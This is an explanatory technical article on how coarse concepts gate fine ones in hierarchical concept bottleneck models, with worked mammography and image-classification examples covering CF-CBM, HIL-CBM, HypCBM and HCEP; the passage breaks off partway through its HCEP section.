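# Coarse-to-fine concepts in medical diagnosis and scene understanding: how broad concepts gate specific ones in interpretable models

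## What does it mean for a coarse concept to gate a fine one?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first scores an input, usually an image, for a list of properties that a person can name, then computes its answer from those scores alone. These properties, such as "has a spiculated margin" (an edge with spikes radiating from it) or "contains a kettle", are called concepts. Most CBMs are flat, meaning that they keep their concepts in one unstructured list. Hierarchical versions sort concepts into coarse and fine ones, or parents and children, and use a gate, a rule that determines from the parent's state whether the child may be active. For example, a model that finds no mass in a mammogram should not report that the mass has a spiculated margin. Medical diagnosis and scene understanding seem well suited to gates, since both involve broad findings with specific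 details that depend on them.

### From image to concepts to answer

The two-step design goes back at least to face and animal recognition systems of 2009, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it and gave it its present name. Their medical example was the grading of knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with 36,369 data points from a long-running study of people at risk. Radiologists had already scored the images for ten concepts, among them bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and had graded the severity of the disease on a scale that the researchers condensed to 0–3. One network, $g$, turns the image $x$ into ten concept values. A small second network, $f$, turns those values into a grade:

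$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Since $f$ never receives the image, the grade can depend on the image only through the ten numbers. This restriction did not reduce accuracy on the knees. The root mean square error was 0.418 grades for the better bottleneck versions and 0.441 for a standard network trained straight from image to grade. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes as concepts, the best bottleneck model was less accurate than the standard one, misnaming 19.9% of the birds compared with 17.5%.

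The bottleneck lets a user intervene in the model's prediction. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that one value, and the model recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this without a radiologist by replacing predicted values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they trained a model with much more weight on the grade than on the concepts, correcting its concepts made the grades slightly worse, because the values no longer represented the concepts they were labelled with.

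Most tasks don't come with ten concepts that experts have already scored. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, usually shortened to LF-CBM, that works without such labels. GPT-3, a language model, generates the concepts from prompts requesting each class's most important features, things commonly seen near it, and its superclasses. Filters then remove concepts that are too long, too close to the class name, near-duplicates of each other or apparently absent from the images. CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and texts in one space so that their similarity can be measured, scores every training image against every remaining concept.

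These scores act as stand-in labels. LF-CBM takes a backbone (a pretrained network that turns an image into numbers) and learns a linear map from its output to one unit per concept, so that each unit's values across the training images follow CLIP's scores for that concept. It removes units that follow those scores poorly. A final linear layer, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, then predicts the class. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the model used 4,505 concepts and reached an accuracy of about 72%, against 76% for the unmodified network. Interventions still work. In one example, the model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, and setting the "a hat" unit to zero corrected the prediction.

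Oikarinen and colleagues caution that the method works best where CLIP works well. For small, specialised datasets with expert labels, including medical ones, they would still use a CBM trained on those labels.

### What a flat list permits

The LF-CBM concept list does not record any hierarchy among its entries. The request for superclasses adds broad concepts to the list alongside specific ones, but the filters may remove a broad concept and keep the specific ones that belong under it. For CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten everyday classes, the filter deleted "animal" because it was too similar to the class "dog" and "vehicle" because it was too similar to "automobile".

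When a parent concept and its child both remain in the model, each has its own unit and makes its own errors. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) gives the absurd example of "Dog" being active while "Animal" is not. The paper measures how often such errors occur using hierarchical consistency, the share of active fine concepts whose coarse concept is also active. Its flat LF-CBM baseline scored 0.63 on SUN397, a scene photograph dataset, and 0.59 on ImageNet, so roughly four in ten active fine concepts had an inactive parent.

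The absolute values of those figures depend as much on the cutoff for counting a concept as active as on the concept list. LF-CBM produces continuous scores, so somebody has to choose that cutoff, and Uyterlinde and colleagues set it to match the sparsity of their own model (how few concepts it activates per image). At their strictest setting, the flat baseline fell to 0.08 and 0.16. The finding that contradictions occur at all is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

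A contradiction can still leave the answer correct, since a linear layer adds up "dog" and "animal" as two separate pieces of evidence. But it undermines the explanation and makes correction slower, because a person who switches "animal" off must also switch "dog" off separately. Koh and colleagues had a similar problem with the birds, where "red wing" and "black wing" were separate concepts. They corrected all the wing colours together in a single query, supplying a structure that the model lacked.

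### Four relations that go by the name of hierarchy

Papers use "hierarchical" for at least four different relations between concepts. For gating, the important difference is whether the fine concept can be true of an image when the coarse one is false. If it can't, switching off the fine concept whenever the coarse one is actually absent removes only false positives.

A broad concept can gate a specific one when the specific one is a kind of the broad one. A border collie is a dog and a dog is an animal, so an image without a dog has no border collie in it. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, organise their system by such levels, though they tie the levels together through training and use no switch. They use only two levels, a class such as "Tibetan Mastiff" and its direct parent "Dog". They leave out "Animal" because its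 defining features, such as being alive and breathing, are hard to find in a picture. A model can only gate on what it detects, so a logically valid gate may still fail if its parent concept is hard to see.

A spiculated margin is an attribute of a mass, not a kind of mass, but it still passes the test because a margin has to be the margin of something. This holds only if the fine concept names the thing it describes. "The mass has a spiculated margin" cannot be true without a mass, whereas "irregular outline" alone could describe anything in the image. Attribute relations are also easy to miss when building a hierarchy from word meanings. Uyterlinde and colleagues, who use WordNet, a database of relations between English words, concede that the cues separating bird species are localised attributes, such as "spotted wing", that do not form WordNet-style parent–child pairs.

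Another coarse-to-fine relation is between a whole image and its regions. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, score coarse concepts on the full image and fine ones on small patches. Using patches makes sense because a model that looks only at the whole image may recognise an elephant and then predict tusks that are out of view. But a patch's position inside an image doesn't determine what the patch may contain. Knowing that a scene is a kitchen makes a kettle statistically more likely, but it doesn't rule out kettles in offices or on campsites. The justification for switching concepts off in this system therefore has to come from the list of attributes attached to each coarse concept, not from the division into patches.

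The order of a network's layers is the remaining possible basis for a gate. *Hierarchical Concept Bottleneck With Compensation Concept Learning* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) attaches concepts to successive layers of a network, matching each concept's granularity to its layer. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) builds on StyleGAN, an image generator whose layers control overall geometry first and local texture last. Both orderings may well help a model learn, but neither justifies a gate, because when a model computes one concept has no bearing on whether another can be true.

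A coarse concept can justifiably gate a fine one if the fine concept is a kind of the coarse one, or an attribute that presupposes it. Scene context only justifies treating a fine concept as more or less likely, and layer order by itself justifies neither. Gating can also work in reverse. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) allows negative sub-concepts, which can be active only when the parent is absent.

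### Hard gates, soft gates and repairs

Suppose a model gives the parent "mass" a score of 0.3 and the child "spiculated margin" a score of 0.9, with 0.5 as the cutoff for being active. The child is active but its parent is not, and there are several ways to deal with this inconsistency.

A hard gate sets excluded fine concepts to zero, however strong the evidence for them. For example, if a parent concept is below the cutoff, a child concept at 0.9 drops to 0. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses a hard gate while searching for new concepts. Its network keeps only the few strongest coarse features, and a finer feature contributes nothing unless its parent is among them.

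A soft gate only lowers the child's weight or probability. The simplest version multiplies the two scores, which here gives 0.27. The child would no longer count as active, but it would still add a little to a later calculation. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses a soft rule of this type, moving an image down a tree of class groups and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. An image of a painted bunting passes from the root to songbirds at 100.00%, to colourful perching birds at 98.99% and to its own species at 99.97%, for a product of 98.96%. The step probabilities also show where the model is uncertain. At one fork, it gives 69.24% to everyday objects and 30.76% to structures and vehicles, so the less likely branch stays open, whereas a hard gate would have closed it.

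After-the-fact consistency leaves both detectors unchanged and corrects their outputs when they conflict. The method comes from research on hierarchical labels, which requires a parent to be at least as probable as its child. *TLMCM Network for Medical Image Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification* (2023) applies it to medical images. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) describes two possible corrections. If "mass" scores 0.3 and "spiculated margin" scores 0.9, we can either lower the child to 0.3 or raise the parent to 0.9. Both results are consistent, but they would lead a doctor to opposite conclusions about whether a mass is present.

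Their own method raises the parent's score inside the network. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) distinguishes this built-in constraint layer from simple post-processing because the layer takes part in training. According to *GHiML* (2026), a system for labelling images of the sea floor, the method remains the predominant framework for such problems. In that literature, "hard" means that the constraint always holds. A hard gate adds the requirement that the parent overrides the child whenever the two conflict.

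### What a hard gate does to precision and recall

In this example, 10% of 10,000 images show a mass, the coarse finding, and half of the masses have a spiculated margin, the fine finding. The coarse detector finds 90% of the masses (a sensitivity of 0.90) and raises a false alarm on 5% of the images without one (a specificity of 0.95). The fine detector finds 80% of the spiculated margins and has a false-positive rate of 0.10. The figures are invented, and we assume that the two detectors err independently, though detectors reading the same image may well not.

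| True state of the image | Images | Fine detector fires | Both detectors fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass with spiculated margin | 500 | 400 | 360 |
| Mass without it | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| No mass | 9,000 | 900 | 45 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,350 | 450 |

Without a gate, the model reports a spiculated margin whenever the fine detector fires. Recall, the share of real findings that it reports, is 400/500 = 0.80. Precision, the share of its reports that are real, is 400/1,350, or about 0.30. Precision is low mainly because images without the finding outnumber those with it by nineteen to one, so even a modest false-positive rate produces more false reports than true ones.

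With a hard gate, the model reports the margin only when both detectors fire. Real findings now have to trigger both detectors, so recall falls to 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. The same requirement reduces false reports on images without a mass from 900 to 45. Precision rises to 360/450 = 0.80.

The gate leads to 40 more missed findings and 860 fewer false reports. This is a net benefit if a missed finding is less than 21.5 times as bad as a false report, which would be debatable in cancer screening.

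Hierarchical consistency cannot settle the argument, because gating and raising the parent both increase it from 0.33 (450/1,350) to 1.00. Raising the parent leaves recall and precision for the margin unchanged at 0.80 and 0.30, but increases false reports of a mass from 450 to 1,305.

Much of the gain arises because the coarse finding is rare. If 90% of the images contained a mass and everything else stayed the same, the hard gate would raise precision only from 0.87 to 0.89 and would still lower recall from 0.80 to 0.72. It would remove 140 false findings, but also 360 real ones.

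## How does a coarse-to-fine concept bottleneck model switch fine concepts on and off?

Panousis and colleagues built the coarse-to-fine concept bottleneck model (CF-CBM) around a hard gate. Coarse concepts restrict which fine concepts count, and a patch of the image must still supply evidence for each fine concept. Recognising an elephant, for example, permits "tusks" but does not switch it on. The patches are meant to stop the model from activating "tusks" when an elephant's tusks are out of view. They also address the opposite error, where the model misses details because a prominent object elsewhere in the picture dominates the comparison with the whole image.

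Pittino and colleagues had already published a hierarchical CBM in 2023, which the CF-CBM paper does not cite. CF-CBM builds directly on *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023), in which Panousis, Ienco and Marcos gave a single-level model a separate on-off switch for each concept in each image. They first presented the two-level version in October 2023, as a "concept pyramid" in *Hierarchical Concept Discovery Models*, and later revised it and renamed it CF-CBM for NeurIPS 2024.

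### The coarse level

CLIP turns a photograph into a vector $v$ and the text of each coarse concept $h$ into a vector $t_h$ of the same dimension. When both vectors are scaled to length one, their dot product $s_h = v \cdot t_h$ is the cosine similarity between the photograph and the concept.

A simple CLIP-based model would pass all these similarities to a linear classifier. CF-CBM first multiplies each one by an indicator $z_h$, which is either 0 or 1. The indicator comes from a Bernoulli distribution, meaning a single yes-or-no draw, and its probability of being 1 is

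$$q_h = \sigma(w_h \cdot v)$$

where $w_h$ is a set of learned weights and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score for class $c$ is then a weighted sum of the similarities that remain:

$$y_c = \sum_h W_{ch}\, z_h\, s_h$$

The model learns the weights $w_h$ instead of storing a switch for every training image, so it can compute indicators for new images. CF-CBM's sparsity can also vary between images of the same class, with a concept on for one photograph of a species and off for another. LF-CBM limits the number of non-zero weights per class, so a concept with a zero weight for a class is unavailable to that class in every image.

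The formula for $q_h$ contains the image vector but not the concept's text, so a concept may have a high CLIP similarity to an image while its indicator is off, or the reverse. In the bird photographs, Panousis and colleagues found that coarse concepts with a higher similarity were active more often on average, although some images showed the opposite pattern. At the fine level, concepts with intermediate similarity were active more often than the most similar ones. Their explanation is that one description may fit many patches, so less similar concepts are used because they provide a more useful signal for classification. An active indicator therefore means that a concept helped to predict the class, but the concept may not be visible in the image.

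### The fine level

The fine level repeats this procedure on pieces of the image. CF-CBM divides the photograph into 16 non-overlapping patches, enlarges each to CLIP's input size of 224 pixels and treats it as an image of its own. Every patch $p$ gets a similarity $s_{p,l}$ and an indicator $z_{p,l}$ for every fine concept $l$. A linear classifier scores the classes for each patch, and each class keeps its highest score:

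$$y_c = \max_p \sum_l W_{cl}\, z_{p,l}\, s_{p,l}$$

The model takes the maximum over patches after applying the linear classifier, so it doesn't sum evidence from different patches. If one patch shows a characteristic beak and another a characteristic tail, the species' score is the higher of the two patch scores. Different classes can take their highest scores from different patches.

The coarse and fine levels each produce a full set of class scores, so the model effectively gives two answers, which may disagree. Panousis and colleagues report the accuracy of each level separately.

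### The link between the levels

So far, the levels are independent. To connect them, CF-CBM gives each of the $H$ coarse concepts its own list of $L$ attributes, which makes $H \times L$ fine concepts in total. An attribute counts in a patch only if its coarse concept is on and its own indicator is on:

$$m_{p,h,l} = z_h \cdot z_{p,h,l}$$

The combined mask $m$ then replaces the fine indicator in the classifier. The gate is hard because a coarse indicator of 0 removes all of that concept's attributes from all 16 patches, however well they match. Hierarchical consistency is 1.00 by construction.

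Equation 11 of the paper is slightly different, because it adds a sum over the coarse concepts. In the symbols used above, it amounts to

$$m_{p,l} \propto \sum_h z_h\, z_{p,h,l}$$

Taken literally, the sum over $h$ merges the first attribute of every active coarse concept into one entry, the second attributes into another, and so on. This would mix unrelated attributes and leave only $L$ entries for $H \times L$ similarities. The version without the sum fits both the surrounding text, which describes a mask that sets irrelevant attributes to zero, and the conference slides by Panousis and colleagues, which show $H \times L$ fine indicators for each patch.

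### One patch by hand

Suppose a model has two coarse concepts, "elephant" and "walrus", with three attributes each. The photograph shows an elephant, and the patch contains its trunk and some coarse hairs, but no tusks. All the numbers in this example are invented. The coarse indicator for "elephant" has a probability of 0.92, and the one for "walrus" has a probability of 0.03. At test time, CF-CBM switches on any indicator with a probability above 0.05, so "elephant" is on and "walrus" is off.

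| Coarse concept | Attribute | Probability | Own indicator | After the gate | Similarity | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant (on) | Tusks | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Elephant (on) | Trunk | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Elephant (on) | Wrinkled skin | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Walrus (off) | Tusks | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Walrus (off) | Whiskers | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
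| Walrus (off) | Flippers | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

"Tusks" appears twice with the same similarity because CLIP compares the patch with the same word both times. Its indicators differ because each entry has its own learned weights. The elephant's "tusks" stays off even though its gate is open, as intended. The hairs on the trunk switch on the walrus's "whiskers", but the gate removes that concept.

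Suppose the classifier's weights for "elephant" are 10 for the trunk, 8 for wrinkled skin and −4 for whiskers, and its weights for "walrus" are −6, 5 and 12. With the gate, this patch gives the elephant 10 × 0.27 + 8 × 0.29 = 5.02 and the walrus −6 × 0.27 + 5 × 0.29 = −0.17. Without the gate, the whiskers would also count, and the elephant would score 4.06 and the walrus 2.71. The elephant's final score at the fine level is 5.02 if no other patch gives it a higher score.

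The gate's effect depends heavily on the cutoff. If the probability of "walrus" rose from 0.03 to 0.06, its gate would open, the concept "whiskers" would return to its full value of 0.24, and the elephant's lead in this patch would shrink from 5.19 to 1.35.

### When classes share attributes

Separate lists are wasteful when many classes have the same attributes, as birds do. The appendix of the paper therefore provides a variant with one common pool of fine concepts and a fixed table, $B$, that records which attributes belong to which coarse concept. For a pool of fur, paws, bricks, eggs and tail, Panousis and colleagues give "cat" the row 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. If only "cat" is on, bricks and eggs cannot contribute. With $Z_H$ for the coarse indicators and $Z_L$ for the fine ones, the mask is

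$$Z \propto (Z_H B^T) \cdot Z_L$$

The first factor counts how many active coarse concepts have each attribute. The first version of the paper multiplied this count by $1/H$ to get an average, but the later version doesn't specify the scale.

This variant is no longer a pure on-off gate, because an attribute gets more weight the more active parents it has. An attribute with no active parent still gets zero. With "elephant" and "walrus" both on, the count is 1 for trunk, wrinkled skin, whiskers and flippers, but 2 for tusks, merely because both animals have them. Dividing all the counts by the same number would still leave tusks with twice the weight of a trunk.

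Panousis and colleagues needed this variant for the bird photographs, which had 312 shared attributes, and the SUN scene photographs, which had 102. Their third dataset, ImageNet, had a separate set of 20 attributes for each class.

### Training the switches

The training data contain the correct class of each image but no correct setting for the indicators. CF-CBM learns the settings by maximising an evidence lower bound, a standard objective for models with hidden variables that rewards good predictions and penalises departures from a prior expectation. Written as a loss to be minimised, it is

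$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}_{\text{coarse}} + \mathrm{CE}_{\text{fine}} + \beta\,(\mathrm{KL}_{\text{coarse}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{fine}})$$

The two cross-entropy terms (CE) measure how badly each level predicts the class. The Kullback–Leibler terms (KL) measure how far the indicators' probabilities are from the prior, with the fine term summed over all patches. The prior gives every concept a probability $\alpha$ of being on. Panousis and colleagues set it to 0.0001, so turning a concept on adds a penalty that better predictions must offset. The factor $\beta$, also 0.0001, scales down the KL terms so that they don't outweigh the cross-entropy terms. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026), which reuses the single-level switch to recognise AI-generated images, describes $\beta$ as controlling the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

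These settings penalise the coarse level very little. An indicator that is certain to be on has a KL term of ln(1/0.0001), or about 9.2, which $\beta$ reduces to 0.0009. Switching on all 200 coarse concepts for a bird photograph would add only 0.18 to the loss as written. Switching on all 312 attributes in all 16 patches would add 4.6, almost as much as the cross-entropy of 5.3 from guessing at random among 200 species.

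Training with the fine level also favors open coarse gates, since closing one removes attributes the fine classifier might need. At test time, information passes only from coarse to fine, so a clearly visible trunk cannot reopen the gate for "elephant". During training, however, the fine classifier's errors also adjust the coarse indicators. When Panousis and colleagues linked the levels, the share of coarse concepts active per image rose from 19% in the single-level model to 50% on birds, from 13% to about 48% on scenes and from 14% to about 27% on ImageNet. The fine classifier's influence during training probably explains much of this rise. They offer a similar explanation, suggesting that the model needs more coarse concepts when it also classifies from patches.

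Changing the prior had a modest effect. Raising $\alpha$ a thousandfold on the birds, from 0.0001 to 0.1, increased the share of active concepts from 50% to 62% at the coarse level and from about 30% to 37% at the fine level. Across ten training runs with different random seeds, the shares had standard deviations of only 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points. The number of active concepts is therefore stable, but two runs could still select different concepts. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* reports how stable the selection itself is across seeds.

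A technical obstacle remains. Training adjusts weights by following gradients, and a draw that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. CF-CBM replaces it during training with the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, which produces numbers between 0 and 1 that mostly lie close to one end. For a concept with probability $q$, a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and a temperature $\lambda$, the relaxed indicator is

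$$\hat{z} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

Suppose $q = 0.7$ and we use CF-CBM's temperature of 0.1. A draw of $u = 0.5$ gives 0.9998 and a draw of $u = 0.2$ gives 0.005, so the result is nearly binary. At a temperature of 1, the same draws would give 0.70 and 0.37. At either temperature, about 70% of draws come out above one half, which matches $q$. The paper's appendix prints $\ln q$ where this formula has the log-odds, $\ln(q/(1-q))$. With $\ln q$, a concept with $q = 1$ would switch on in only half the draws.

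Training takes little compute because CLIP stays fixed, so the researchers compute its vectors once and then train only linear layers. On one graphics card, 1,000 passes through the bird or scene data took about 10 minutes, and 100 passes through ImageNet took about four hours.

### From probabilities to switches at test time

In the first version of the paper, the model drew random indicators also at test time, so the same photograph could receive different explanations each time. In the revised version, the model uses the probabilities directly and switches on every concept whose probability exceeds 0.05. Panousis and colleagues found that lower thresholds made no significant difference, while higher ones removed concepts that still had a considerable probability of being active.

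The threshold makes explanations repeatable, but it makes the gate more permissive than it was in training. A coarse concept with a probability of 0.06 was on in about 6% of training draws but is always on at test time. If one of its attributes also has a probability of 0.06, the two were on together in about one training draw in 280, but at test time the attribute always passes the gate.

Half of the 200 bird species are active for an average photograph, so the gate excludes an attribute only if none of about a hundred species has it. It probably excludes few bird attributes outright. The gate also appears loose on ImageNet. Panousis and colleagues looked for attributes that were active in more than 40% of the photographs of Sussex spaniels, and found some from the lists for the Australian terrier, the soft-coated wheaten terrier and the collie. They present these as relevant discoveries,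 which they may be, but an attribute from the collie's list can pass the gate only if "collie", or another class with the same attribute, is active in those photographs too.

### The coarse concepts are the class names

In all three datasets, the coarse concepts are the names of the classes the model must predict, according to slides by Panousis and colleagues. For ImageNet, the coarse level compares a photograph with "Arctic fox" and 999 other class names, then predicts the class from those comparisons. No broader concept, such as "animal" or "fox", sits above them. "Coarse" refers to the whole image and its main subject, and the gate amounts to a shortlist of possible answers. The equivalent in mammography would be to let the diagnosis "cancer" determine whether the model may report a spiculated margin, whereas a clinically sensible gate would depend on whether a mass is present.

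This also weakens the logical case for switching attributes off. Other birds have black wings, so the attribute doesn't presuppose an albatross the way a spiculated margin presupposes a mass. The albatross's entry "black wings" would presuppose one only if it meant "the albatross's black wings", but CLIP compares the patch with the attribute's text alone.

The lists vary in quality. For birds and scenes, they summarise the datasets' annotations of which attributes belong to which class. For ImageNet, Panousis and colleagues randomly drew 20 descriptions per class from a set that Yang and colleagues had generated with a language model. The descriptions for the Sussex spaniel include "good companion dog" and "weighing between 40 and 60 pounds", which no patch of a photograph can show. If such an attribute is active, its indicator must be responding to something else in the patch that helps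 identify the breed.

Linking the levels made the fine classifier more accurate on all three datasets. But with class names in the gate, part of that gain may come from narrowing the possible answers rather than from the attributes.

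## How can a hierarchy constrain concepts without an on-off switch?

When CF-CBM closes a coarse gate, fine evidence cannot reopen it. Three models from 2026 use a hierarchy without an on-off gate. HIL-CBM adds terms to the training loss, HypCBM places concepts in a curved space, and Hierarchical Concept Embedding and Pursuit (HCEP) searches a concept tree from the top down.

### Two levels joined by training losses

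Xie and colleagues' system, HIL-CBM, has the broader level that CF-CBM lacks. The language model GPT-4 sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 categories such as "dog", the 200 bird species into 70, and the 365 scene types of the Places365 dataset into nine. A bird category contains about three species on average and a scene category about 40 scene types, so knowing the category narrows down the answer much more for birds.

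Each level has its own concept list, concept layer and sparse classifier. The coarse layer might use "has four legs" to predict "dog", while the fine layer uses "black and white fur" to predict "border collie". Both layers receive the same backbone output, and training aligns their units with CLIP's scores, as in LF-CBM. The model's tree connects classes, and the model does not record which fine concept belongs to which coarse one. Two losses are meant to carry the tree's structure over to the rest of the model.

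The visual consistency loss makes the two concept layers depend on the same part of the image. It uses Grad-CAM, a method that follows gradients back through a network to map which regions influence an output. If $S_H$ is the map for the coarse layer and $S_L$ the map for the fine layer, the loss is their squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} = \lVert S_H - S_L \rVert^2$$

If the coarse layer responds to the dog in a photograph and the fine layer to the sofa behind it, the loss is high. But each map describes the sum of all the concepts in its layer, so the loss cannot match individual concepts. "Has feathers" at the coarse level and "black and white fur" at the fine level could both respond to the same dog without a penalty from this term.

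The other loss acts on the two classifiers. Xie and colleagues first train them separately, then train them together with a tree-path loss from *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (2024). During joint training, weights that were zero stay at zero, which keeps the explanations short. The tree-path loss puts the scores for all fine and coarse labels through a single softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For a photograph of a golden retriever, it is

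$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TK}} = -\ln p(\text{golden retriever}) - \ln p(\text{dog})$$

The two correct labels share the total probability, so the loss is lowest when each has a probability of one half. The original version also averages over the levels. Xie and colleagues omit this averaging, which doubles the loss and adds a constant. This has the same effect on training as doubling the loss's weight.

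They describe the loss as directly penalising predictions that are inconsistent with the tree, but the formula does something slightly different. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two fine labels, "golden retriever" and "tabby", and two coarse ones, "dog" and "cat". The photograph again shows a golden retriever. At each level, the model gives one label a probability of 0.45 and the other 0.05.

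| Fine prediction | Coarse prediction | On one branch? | Tree-path loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | Dog | Yes | 1.60 |
| Tabby | Dog | No | 3.79 |
| Tabby | Cat | Yes | 5.99 |

The contradictory pair "tabby" and "dog" has a lower loss than the consistent pair "tabby" and "cat" because "dog" is correct. The loss therefore penalises wrong labels rather than contradictions. The tree matters only because a training image's correct labels always lie on one branch, so two classifiers that are both right will agree.

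The shared softmax links the levels during training, since a high score for "cat" leaves less probability for "golden retriever". At test time, each classifier predicts independently. Even with the loss, the fine prediction fell outside the predicted coarse category for about 10% of bird photographs and 16% of ImageNet photographs. HIL-CBM uses a mask only when a person corrects the category, and the mask then excludes all classes outside the corrected category.

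### Cones in hyperbolic space

Most CLIP-based models use cosine similarity, which is symmetric. "Dog" is as similar to "animal" as "animal" is to "dog", so cosine similarity cannot represent the fact that every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. HypCBM, by Uyterlinde and colleagues, replaces it with an asymmetric test of whether an image lies inside the concept's region.

These regions lie in hyperbolic space, where the circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius. The number of branches in a tree also grows exponentially with depth, so hyperbolic space can keep apart branches that flat space would crowd together. HypCBM takes its positions from HyCoCLIP, a hyperbolic version of CLIP whose training puts general concepts near the origin and specific ones farther out. HypCBM leaves HyCoCLIP unchanged and trains only a sparse linear classifier on top.

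Each concept has an entailment cone, which opens away from the origin and should contain everything to which the concept applies. Let $u$ be the position of the concept and $x$ that of the image. The half-aperture, the angle between the cone's axis and its edge, is

$$\omega = \arcsin\frac{2K}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the curvature of the space and $K$ the general width of the cones. Uyterlinde and colleagues use $\kappa = 0.1$ and $K = 0.04$. A concept near the origin has a small norm $\lVert u\rVert$ and so a wide cone, which suits a general concept.

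To test an image, draw a line from the origin through the concept and beyond it, and another line from the concept to the image. The angle between them at the concept is the exterior angle:

$$\phi = \arccos\frac{x_0 + u_0\,\kappa\langle x,u\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert\sqrt{(\kappa\langle x,u\rangle)^2 - 1}}$$

Here $x_0 = \sqrt{1/\kappa + \lVert x\rVert^2}$ is an extra coordinate that places the point on the curved surface, $u_0$ is its equivalent for the concept, and $\langle x,u\rangle = x\cdot u - x_0u_0$. The image is inside the cone if $\phi$ is smaller than $\omega$. The activation is the margin of inclusion, which measures how far inside it is relative to the width of the cone:

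$$a = \max\left(0,\ \eta - \frac{\phi}{\omega}\right)$$

With $\eta = 1$, the activation would reach zero exactly at the cone's edge. Uyterlinde and colleagues used 1.4 or 1.5, which widens every cone by 40% or 50%. For ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they chose the value that best separated true parent–child pairs in WordNet from random pairs. That method worked poorly for scenes and birds, so they tuned $\eta$ on validation images instead.

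Suppose "animal" is at (0.3, 0) and an image is at (0.8, 0.5) in a two-dimensional version of the space. The half-aperture is arcsin(0.843), or 57.5°, and the exterior angle is 45.5°. With $\eta = 1.4$, the activation is 1.4 − 45.5/57.5 = 0.61. An image with an exterior angle above 80.5° would have an activation of exactly zero, so the explanation can be sparse without a separate switch for each concept.

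In a flat plane, the exterior angle in this example would be 45.0°, which is almost the same. The concepts in HypCBM all lie in this nearly flat region near the origin. Uyterlinde and colleagues report that setting $K$ to 0.1 would have opened every concept's cone to the full 90°, which implies that all the norms are below about 0.63. A circle at that distance is less than 1% longer than a flat circle of the same radius. The exponential room for branches therefore probably matters less than the cones, at least among the concepts. Uyterlinde and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effects of the geometry and the activation rule.

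### Why the cones do not guarantee consistency

Uyterlinde and colleagues call the activations "hierarchically consistent by construction". This would be true if the cones were nested. If the cone of "dog" lay entirely inside the cone of "animal", any image that activated "dog" would also activate "animal".

Their own measurements suggest that the cones are usually not nested. For 4,504 parent–child pairs from WordNet, they calculated how much they would have to widen the parent's cone to include the child. The fitted average is

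$$\eta_{\text{text}} \approx 8.62\,(\lVert u_{\text{parent}}\rVert - 0.09)$$

HypCBM removes concepts with a norm below 0.27, roughly the most generic fifth of the list. At a norm of 0.27, the formula still gives 1.55. So on the fitted line, a child lies outside its parent's cone at every remaining norm, even after the widening HypCBM applies to images.

In our example, the formula gives a widening of 1.81 for "animal", which has a norm of 0.3. Suppose "dog" has a norm of 0.5 and points 70° away from "animal". Including "dog" would take a widening of 1.84, so it is close to an average child. An image in the same direction as "dog" but with a norm of 1 is at an exterior angle of 0° from "dog" and 88.2° from "animal". "Dog" gets the highest possible activation, 1.4, and "animal" gets zero.

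Multiplying every half-aperture by the same factor would cause violations even if the original cones were perfectly nested, because a narrow cone would then extend past the side of a wide one. Accordingly, HypCBM's measured consistency was higher than the flat baseline's but below 1 at every setting. Its geometry makes violations less likely because the wide cones around general concepts contain more images.

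The method also depends on a backbone whose training arranged the concepts by generality. Ordinary CLIP scales all its vectors to the same length. If we move them into hyperbolic space, every concept is equally far from the origin and has the same cone width, so the difference between general and specific concepts disappears.

### A search down the concept tree

*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) uses CLIP's ordinary flat space. Its method, HCEP, needs a tree of categories, such as WordNet's, and a vector for each category. A class's vector is the average of CLIP's vectors for its images, and a broader category's vector is the average of its children's vectors.

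The model describes an image with the differences between categories. The vector for "polar bear" minus the vector for "bear", for example, should represent whatever distinguishes polar bears, such as white fur. The vector for a cat is then a sum along one path:

$$a_{\text{cat}} = a_{\text{animal}} + (a_{\text{mammal}} - a_{\text{animal}}) + (a_{\text{cat}} - a_{\text{mammal}})$$

Recovering the concepts in an image means finding the path whose terms sum most closely to the image's vector. Nguyen and colleagues give two geometric conditions that make this easier.

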